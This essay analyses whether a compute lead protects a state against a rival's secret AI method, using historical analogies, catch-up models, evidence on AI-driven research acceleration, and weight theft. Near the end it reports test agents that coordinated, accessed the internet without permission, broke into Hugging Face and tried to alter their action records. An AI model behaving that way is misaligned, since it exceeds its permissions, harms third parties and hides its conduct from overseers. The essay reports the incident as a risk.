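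Britain's shipyards were valuable whether Britain or a rival moved first. The navy began Dreadnought in October 1905 and commissioned it in December 1906, saving time partly by using guns and turrets it already had for other ships. According to 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the First World War, the US Navy began its first equivalents in December 1906 and did not complete them until early 1910. Britain had 29 dreadnought battleships and battlecruisers by the outbreak of war and never lost its lead.

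A compute lead is a better hedge than a large fleet was. A wooden battleship could not be converted into a dreadnought, but most chips that run an old training method can also run a new one. In this respect, chips are more like the shipyards, which could switch to building the new design, than like the ships.

### The fast second

Economists have studied the same strategy among companies. William Baldwin and Gerald Childs named it in *The Fast Second and Rivalry in Research and Development* (1969). A large company may do better to let a smaller rival introduce a new product, see whether it sells, and then copy it quickly. The large company avoids paying for ideas that fail, and its factories, salespeople and existing customers help it win back the market. Segerstrom lists their work among economic models in which a firm can choose between innovating and imitating. The strategy depends on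 copying being cheap and quick.

The economist Edwin Mansfield and his colleagues collected data on the cost and time of imitating 48 new products from companies in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. Mansfield reports in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that imitation cost on average 65 percent as much as the original innovation and took 70 percent as long. The cost ratio varied widely, and for about half of the products it was either below 40 percent or above 90 percent. Competitors had already copied 34 of the products. For the other 14, Mansfield relied on estimates from the innovating company, which might overrate the difficulty of copying its own work.

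Patents gave little protection. Within four years, competitors had imitated 60 percent of the successful patented products, and the median patent raised the cost of imitation by only 11 percent. Patenting two of the unpatented products would have made them easier to copy, because the company would have had to disclose information it was keeping secret.

In a separate study of 100 American companies, Mansfield found that rivals generally learned of a decision to develop a product within 12 to 18 months. They learned in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year.

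These figures give a rough idea of how far behind a fast second would be. Suppose a project takes T months, a competitor learns of it d months after it starts, and copying takes 0.7T. The copy then appears

d − 0.3T

months after the original. For a three-year project that a competitor hears about after 15 months, the lag is only about four months. If the competitor learns nothing until the product is on sale, the lag is 25 months. Most of the advantage of being a fast second comes from hearing early, and a rival state with a secret program would try to prevent exactly that.

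Mansfield's data support the premises that knowledge spreads and that others can use it, but only for companies that sell what they invent. A customer can buy a new drug or machine and analyze it. A method for training AI models is more like a manufacturing process, which stays inside the company. Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) surveyed more than 100 industries and found that secrecy protected new processes better than new products.

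Even when a method is not secret, others may be slow to adopt it. It usually took more than ten years for all the major American companies in the coal, steel, railroad and brewing industries to begin using an important new technique. For about one product in seven in Mansfield's sample, copying cost at least as much as inventing, often because the innovator had practical know-how that was not in any patent.

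Another of Mansfield's findings supports the hedge. Companies and countries that spend heavily on research tend to adopt other people's inventions faster, which he attributes to research helping them see what others are doing. A state with more research compute would presumably have the same advantage, as long as some of its rival's work was visible.

### Public-key cryptography

Security agencies do not sell their discoveries, and two cases from cryptography show how long they can keep them secret. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. Public-key cryptography removes that step. The recipient publishes one key that anyone can use to encode a message, and keeps a second, private key that decodes it.

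James Ellis, at Britain's signals intelligence agency GCHQ, showed that public-key cryptography was possible. His colleague Clifford Cocks then found a practical way to do it, and Malcolm Williamson found another. A bibliography on Safari Books Online gives the dates of Ellis's and Cocks's internal reports, and O'Reilly lists Williamson's.

| Discovery | Inside GCHQ | In public | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
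| Encryption is possible without a shared secret key | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | About six years |
| The method now called RSA | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1977 | About three and a half years |
| The method now called Diffie-Hellman | Williamson, 1974 to 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | Two years at most |

The American academics did not know about the British work on public-key cryptography (U.S. Department of Defense, *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*). GCHQ made it public only in December 1997. On December 16, the cryptographer Matt Blaze sent a mailing list the link to Ellis's account, calling it easily the most interesting paper he had seen in a while (*secret history of the development of PK crypto*, 1997). Whitfield Diffie accepted that the British had made the discovery in parallel (Times Higher Education, *Going to war over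 prime numbers*).

This is good evidence for independent rediscovery, because the secrecy held and others still found the idea within six years. Progress was also faster in public. GCHQ took almost four years to get from Ellis's proof to Cocks's method, while outsiders took about a year to get from Diffie and Hellman's paper to RSA. Publication probably helped by getting many more people to work on the problem.

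The case is much less reassuring about detection, because outsiders had no official confirmation that anyone had been ahead of them until 21 years after the public rediscovery. If outsiders had not already been looking for the method, they would have had no reason to start.

GCHQ gained little from its head start. Singh (1999) writes in *The Alternative History of Public-Key Cryptography* that computers of the early 1970s were too slow to make the method practical. Schneier adds in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that the British did not see it as a way to manage keys and never thought of digital signatures, which let a recipient check who sent a message. The academics came up with both ideas. A small secret group may therefore miss the best uses of its discovery.

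### Differential cryptanalysis

The second case lasted longer. In the early 1970s IBM designed a cipher that the US government adopted in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard, or DES. It scrambles a block of text in 16 rounds using a secret key. The government published the whole algorithm but not the reasons for its design.

Differential cryptanalysis is a way to attack such ciphers. The attacker encodes two messages that differ in a known way and compares the results. Both messages pass through the same key, so the key cancels out of the difference between them. Some differences turn up more often than chance would predict. In one of the lookup tables that DES uses, a particular input difference produces the same output difference for 8 of the 32 possible pairs, when chance would give 2. The attacker can work back to the key by following the most likely differences through each round.

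IBM's designers knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974, as one of them revealed twenty years later in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994). He says that the team strengthened DES against the technique but kept quiet after discussions with the National Security Agency, because publication would have weakened an advantage that the United States had over other countries. Many outsiders noticed the silence and suspected a hidden weakness in DES, but the team was concealing the reason for its strength.

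Academics came close to differential cryptanalysis in 1988, when Bert den Boer used message differences to break a simplified Japanese cipher. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir began work on it that year, and the full technique appeared in print in 1990, sixteen years after IBM had it. Researchers had been able to study DES for thirteen of those years and had worked out several of its design rules.

A fairly large group also kept the secret. Coppersmith names ten IBM developers and mentions several consultants, and an unknown number of people at the NSA knew too. If 30 people knew in all and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the technique in any month, the rate used earlier for AI laboratories, the chance of keeping it out of print for sixteen years would have been 0.3 percent. An even chance would require a monthly rate of about one in 8,000 per person. People chosen and trained for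 secrecy may leak far less than the earlier example assumed. But one famous success is a biased sample, and a foreign agency could have learned the technique without telling anyone.

### Knowledge and machines

Extra machines would not have made up for ignorance in either case. Biham and Shamir (1990), in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, could break an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer. Trying all 7.2 × 10^16 keys in five minutes would instead have taken about 24 billion such computers, if each tested 10,000 keys a second. This comparison overstates the new method's advantage somewhat, because the attacker has to get the target's own machine to encode chosen messages. Breaking the full 16 rounds of DES required about 1.6 × 10^14 chosen messages, which Coppersmith considered infeasible.

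Hardware did not determine who made these discoveries either. According to Singh, Cocks worked out his method in about half an hour one evening. Britain surely had fewer computers than the United States, and Schneier points out that outsiders don't know whether the NSA had the idea before hearing it from the British.

In AI, a compute lead becomes useful again once its holder has the rival's idea, so the cryptography cases are mainly a warning about how long it can take to get that idea.

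They may also understate the wait. When Coppersmith published his account, Shamir challenged him to say that IBM had found no stronger attack on DES since. Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* records that Coppersmith chose to remain silent.

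## Whether a rival could profit before its method is copied

GCHQ gained little from its head start in public-key cryptography, but a secret advance in AI could bring a much larger gain. The hedge's last premise is that the rival gains nothing lasting before the state catches up, and this premise could fail in two ways. The rival's AI might help it make further advances, so that its lead grows while the state is still copying the first one. Or the rival might use its lead to do something that copying cannot reverse, such as stealing military secrets.

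### How long before the rival draws level

Suppose the state's algorithms improve threefold a year and compute grows equally fast in both countries. The rival's secret method gives it an immediate efficiency gain, g, and also speeds up its research, so that it makes s years of ordinary algorithmic progress every year. If the state's compute lead is R, the rival draws level after

T = ln(R/g) / ((s − 1) ln 3)

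years. The top of the fraction measures how much of the lead survives the initial gain, and the bottom is the rate at which faster research wears it away. With s = 2, the rival's algorithms improve ninefold a year and the state's threefold, so the lead shrinks by a factor of three each year. If g = 3, a tenfold lead falls at once to 3.3 to 1, and the rival's faster research erases the rest in about 13 months. If g = 5, the lead falls to 2 to 1 and lasts less than eight months.

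| Initial secret gain (g), with R = 10 | Months to draw level, s = 1.5 | s = 2 | s = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35 | 18 | 9 |
| 3 | 26 | 13 | 7 |
| 5 | 15 | 8 | 4 |

The copying lags described earlier were four months between the releases of o1 and R1, an average of seven months for Chinese models, and perhaps 14 months if OpenAI was using o1 long before releasing it. With s = 2, a state that copied the method in four months would be in time whether g was 3 or 5. A seven-month lag would leave six months to spare with g = 3 but only about two weeks with g = 5. A 14-month lag would be too long with either value.

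These figures use a national lead of ten to one. With Parrack's estimate of a 3.5-fold lead between individual laboratories, a rival laboratory with g = 3 and s = 2 would catch up in less than two months, which is less time than anyone has taken to copy a major method.

Drawing level does the rival limited good if the state copies the method soon afterwards. But copying the original method gives the state only the gain g, and the rival may have made further discoveries that it also kept secret. After a lag of L years, the state's lead returns to

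R / 3^((s − 1)L)

instead of R. With s = 2, a tenfold lead comes back as 5.3 to 1 after seven months and 2.8 to 1 after 14. Only after about 25 months would copying the original method leave the state with no lead at all. If that method is also what sped up the rival's research, the state's research speeds up too once it has copied it, and the lead stops shrinking.

A constant s is too simple if each improvement in AI speeds up the search for the next. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) considers what would happen once AI systems did all the research. The outcome depends on r, the returns to research effort. If r is above 1, each round of progress adds more than enough AI research labor to make up for ideas getting harder to find, and progress accelerates. The paper cites central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three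 areas of AI research. At those values, with no other bottleneck, progress would be ten times as fast as today within about 1.5 years.

If r is constant, the pace follows a curve of the form 1/(1 − kt), where t is the time in years. With k = 0.6, it reaches ten times its starting value after 1.5 years. The table compares a rival on that curve with one whose research is twice as fast from the start. It shows the state's lead after the state copies the original method, assuming that the state's own research has not sped up.

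| Copying lag | Rival twice as fast throughout | Rival accelerating to ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | State leads 6.9 to 1 | State leads 9.6 to 1 |
| 7 months | State leads 5.3 to 1 | State leads 8.6 to 1 |
| 14 months | State leads 2.8 to 1 | State leads 4.0 to 1 |
| 18 months | State leads 1.9 to 1 | Rival leads 1.3 to 1 |

The accelerating rival cuts into the state's lead less at first, but if it keeps its method secret for four more months, a fourfold lead becomes a deficit. A state that expects such acceleration should therefore care much more about avoiding an 18-month lag than about shortening a seven-month one.

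### Faster research needs chips too

Amodei has written that because AI can help make smarter AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". The main objection, when the leader is short of chips, is that researchers need compute to test their ideas. Even a rival with a million AI researchers could have to delay experiments until its cluster had room to run them.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how serious this limit is by estimating the elasticity of substitution, σ, between research compute and human labor. If σ is well above 1, a laboratory can make up for missing compute with more thought, for example by designing better experiments. If σ is close to zero, extra researchers add almost nothing without extra compute. Whitfill and Wu used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic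 and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to see how compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages.

Their baseline estimate of σ was 2.58, which means that labor substitutes easily for compute. A second version assumed that what matters is the number of experiments a laboratory can run at close to the size of its largest model, which depends on research compute divided by training compute. The estimate then fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

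The two estimates have opposite implications for the hedge, and the data are not good enough to show which is right. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed. The baseline estimate is also sensitive to method. They describe all their checks as giving similar results, but when they calculated the price of compute differently, the baseline dropped to 0.89, which would make compute and labor mild complements.

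In the second version, a rival's secret efficiency gain makes its experiments more productive but also makes its largest model effectively bigger, so the number of near-frontier experiments it can run does not change. The state's advantage is limited for the same reason. A laboratory with ten times the compute that trains models ten times as large can run no more experiments at its own frontier than the smaller laboratory can at its own. The rival is at a disadvantage only when it tries to work at the state's scale.

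Later writers have mostly taken a middle position, equivalent to σ = 1. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

By this formula, a rival with a tenth of the state's research compute and the same research labor progresses about 35 percent as fast. It needs 6.6 times the state's labor to match the state's pace and 23 times to go twice as fast (s = 2). A secret method that produced far better AI researchers could supply that labor. But American laboratories also have AI researchers, and the rival's would have to do 23 times as much work as theirs for the rival to progress twice as fast.

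Running AI researchers also takes chips, though probably not so many that chips would be the main constraint. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's compute could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs. A tenth of that compute could still support hundreds of thousands.

In Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the limit is the work AI cannot yet do. Research consists of many tasks, and AI can perform a share α of them. People do the rest, and because the tasks complement each other, the ones left to people hold up the others. With L human researchers and AI labor equal to X researchers, total research capacity is

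[α^(1/σ) X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − α)^(1/σ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

as long as α is below X/(L + X). Here σ describes how easily one task can stand in for another, and Tadepalli sets it at 0.61.

The formula shows how the value of a compute lead changes as AI takes over more of the work. Suppose the state and the rival have the same number of human researchers, but the state's chips can run 100 AI researchers per human and the rival's can run 10.

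| Share of research tasks AI can do | State's research capacity, compared with humans alone | Rival's | State's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 5.5 times | 4.3 times | 1.3 to 1 |
| 90 percent | 68 times | 11 times | 6.2 to 1 |

While people still do half the research tasks, the state gains little from its extra chips because its human researchers are the bottleneck. Once AI does nine-tenths of the tasks, most of the chip advantage becomes a research advantage. The rival's shortage of compute therefore hurts it least early in automation, before faster research compounds enough to matter.

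Tadepalli also estimates whether research could keep accelerating with no new chips or people. For that to happen, each doubling of cumulative research must more than double both the AI labor that the same chips supply and the ceiling set by the tasks only humans can do. His central estimates are 1.07 doublings for AI labor and 3.45 for the ceiling, and both conditions held in 49 percent of his simulations. The labor condition is usually harder to meet, so a secret method that let a rival run AI researchers on fewer chips would help meet it. But the model leaves out compute for experiments and training, and including it should worsen the odds for a rival short of chips.

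Other work supports the same conclusion less precisely. Epoch AI notes that innovations that help only at large scale make compute a bottleneck for a purely software-driven acceleration. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) ties growth in the length of tasks AI can complete to growth in compute, on the view that compute spending also drives algorithmic progress. Its model assumes that a software-only runaway cannot happen, so it cannot be evidence against one. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed, since researchers still dispute how much they can learn about large models from small experiments. They also point out that training a leading model can take three months or more, which delays each round of feedback however good the AI researchers are.

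### Where research has already sped up

The best evidence that AI already speeds up AI research concerns Anthropic, an American company. It comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which Lorica (2026) summarizes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. A small team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data on released and unreleased models, compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current speed-up to AI. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

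The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analyzed the benchmarks, and dropped to 1.4 times when the team included other laboratories' models.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Tadepalli replies that compute for experiments probably increased, because a company whose researchers can suddenly test many more ideas has a strong reason to give them more chips. He argues that counting this increase brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. If he is right, a rival could not match Anthropic's acceleration without buying or diverting a lot of compute, which would make compute superiority a better hedge. However, he inferred the increase from the company's incentives.

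*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, published in September, finds weaker feedback than METR's report would suggest. It calculates that acceleration can sustain itself only if each one-point gain on Epoch AI's index of model ability raises research productivity by at least 15 percent. Since coding agents appeared, each point has raised productivity by about 9 percent, though that figure is rising.

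Doubling the overall pace of AI progress requires more than doubling the pace of algorithmic progress, because training compute also contributes. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that algorithmic progress has sped up two to three times. She thinks this took roughly a tenfold increase in what researchers get done, because they also depend on compute for experiments. Anthropic's staff informally report an increase of about twelvefold.

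In the timing model, this means that the state's research might be faster than the rival's. If the state's algorithms now improve ninefold a year while the rival's still improve threefold, the state gains a factor of three on the rival every year. Suppose the rival secretly found a thirtyfold gain and led by 3 to 1 despite having a tenth of the compute. The state would catch up in a year through its own progress, without copying the method or even knowing about it. If the state's research were three times as fast as the rival's, so that its algorithms improved 27-fold a year, it would catch up in six months.

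The danger is a rival whose research speeds up even more. If the state's research ran at 2.5 times its historical pace and the rival's ran twice as fast as that, the 13 months in the first example would shrink to about five, and the eight months to three. There is no reason to expect copying lags to shrink in proportion, because noticing a hidden method does not get faster when research does. But for the reasons already given, a rival with a tenth of the chips would struggle to reach that pace.

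Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, translate METR's findings into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. The group, part of the AI Futures Project, now thinks that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Three months earlier, even the member who expected such AI soonest gave it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. The forecast could change this much again, and much of it extrapolates from a short period at one company. If it is even roughly right, though, a company relying on superior compute may have to copy a rival's method within months rather than years.

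Other American laboratories gain from Anthropic's speed-up only if its methods spread, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace of progress had hardly changed. The acceleration becomes clear once unreleased models are counted. An American analyst who follows only a Chinese laboratory's released models could miss a similar acceleration there.

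### Stealing the leader's models

A rival can also get around its shortage of chips by stealing a finished model. The state might use ten units of compute to train a model, while a thief who copies the weights needs almost none to obtain it. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario that became influential among forecasters, includes such a theft by China. Lifland and colleagues now think that if an American company soon trains an AI able to replace its researchers, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights.

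The theft removes the state's advantage in the quality of that model, but the state can still run more copies because the rival has only a tenth of the chips. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, as estimated earlier, the rival could train an equally good model itself about 11 months later. One theft therefore saves it 11 months at most, while the state goes on to train a better model. If the rival's spies could copy every new model, it would always be close to the frontier, however few chips it had.

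Theft is more dangerous if the rival also has a secret method that cuts the compute for running models to a tenth, because it can then run as many copies of the stolen model as the state can. The state would still have an advantage in running experiments and training the next model. It might not notice that it no longer had a better model or could run more copies, because the stolen model would look like its own and the rival would have no reason to sell access to it.

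Securing model weights is therefore part of the hedge, because the state loses much of the benefit of its extra chips each time the rival steals a model trained on them.

### Gains that outlast the secret

Even if research never compounds, the rival could use its temporary advantage for a single operation. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could use a burst of AI progress to turn a modest lead in military research or operations, for example in cyberspace, into a decisive one. Whether the hedge works then depends on how much of its loss the state with more compute can recover by copying the method.

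| Use of the advantage | What the state can recover by copying the method | What the rival keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into computer networks | The ability to find and fix the same weaknesses | Data already taken, and hidden access until someone finds it |
| Breaking codes | Secure communication in future, with new keys or ciphers | Everything already read, including old messages it had recorded |
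| A military operation | Its former strength relative to the rival | Territory, and whatever it destroyed |
| Diplomatic pressure | Its bargaining position in later talks | Concessions and agreements already made |

A state that copies its rival's method can match the rival's AI abilities, so the hedge works well when the rival's advantage lies in what its AI can do next month. It works poorly when the rival has already obtained secret information. If a rival reads ten years of stored diplomatic cables, the state can change its ciphers the next day, but the rival still knows what was in them. Military losses fall in between, since a state can retake territory, though doing so takes many lives and resources.

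Each time the rival uses its advantage, it also risks revealing that it has one. If every use carries a one-in-ten chance of discovery, independently of the others, the secret has a 59 percent chance of lasting through five uses and a 35 percent chance of lasting through ten. When the British located a convoy from decoded German messages in the Second World War, they sometimes sent a reconnaissance aircraft over it before attacking, so that the Germans would believe the aircraft had found it. A government with a breakthrough in AI could use similar cover stories, or save the breakthrough for one operation important enough to justify losing the secret.

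A reliable hedge could make that operation more tempting. A rival that expects to keep its advantage for five years can wait, but one that expects the state to copy its method in seven months and run it on ten times the chips has a reason to act before then. The state is also tempted to act early if it suspects a breakthrough that it cannot yet copy. Chan and colleagues similarly argue that an intelligence explosion could lead rivals to take or threaten preemptive action. A compute lead reduces the rival's long-run gains, but it doesn't give either side a reason to wait.

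A compute lead helps the state defend itself before it has the rival's method. With ten times as many chips as its rival, it can run many more copies of an older model to search its own software for weaknesses. This works if the older model can find the weaknesses and the state fixes them quickly. Chan and colleagues expect attack and defense to keep pace with each other in largely digital areas such as cyberspace, since AI can speed up both. They are more pessimistic about biology, because a virus spreads by itself while someone has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person. A state that copied a rival's biological research method in a week would still need months to build defenses against what the rival had made with it.

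Decisive operations may also be rarer than the warnings suggest. Chan and colleagues note that AI could become superhuman in narrow fields long before it is superhuman in general, and that even general superhuman ability might not speed up technology much, because experiments and supply chains take time. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* similarly distinguishes narrow gains in AI research from broad gains in useful work. A rival whose secret method helped it raise its own benchmark scores much faster might still have nothing to use against anyone before the method spread.

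### When copying works too well

If the state copies a large gain, its own AI improves suddenly. A thirtyfold efficiency gain equals about three years of algorithmic progress at the threefold yearly rate, and the state would get all of it in one training run. In the earlier example of a tenfold lead, the state would have 300 units of effective compute and the rival 30. Nobody would have experience with a model trained at 300. The rival might have learned some of the new method's dangers at 30, but it would not share them.

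A state in that position would feel pressure to use the model before testing it properly. Its officials would have just learned that a rival had been ahead without their noticing, and they would not know for how long or what else it had found. Extra chips do little to speed up safety tests, so an impatient government would see cutting the tests short as the obvious way to save time.

The timing model suggests that a state with a large compute lead gains little by hurrying. If the rival's research is twice as fast as the state's, a state that began with a tenfold lead would recover a lead of 5.3 to 1 after a copying lag of seven months. Another month spent on testing would reduce that to 4.8 to 1. The state could accept that delay, but a state with a lead of 1.25 to 1 probably could not. Having time to test is one of the better arguments for a large lead, although the argument fails if the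 rival is about to use its advantage in a way that copying cannot reverse.

Skipping the tests could have serious consequences. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 internal AI agents separate cybersecurity tests. The agents set up a shared message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information, and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. These agents were ordinary successors to earlier models. A system several years more advanced, built with a method its engineers had known for a few months, would presumably be harder to predict.

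The state could reduce the risk by first using the new model only for work that people can check, such as finding flaws in its own software, and by keeping older models in service elsewhere. Caution would be harder in AI research, where delay would set the state back most if progress compounds. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to ensure that an AI capable of replacing their researchers would share its developers' goals, and that letting such a system build its own successors would leave everyone in an extremely bad position. The danger would be the same whether the method came from an American or a Chinese laboratory, but a state that copied it in a hurry and ran it on ten times the chips would probably face that danger first.
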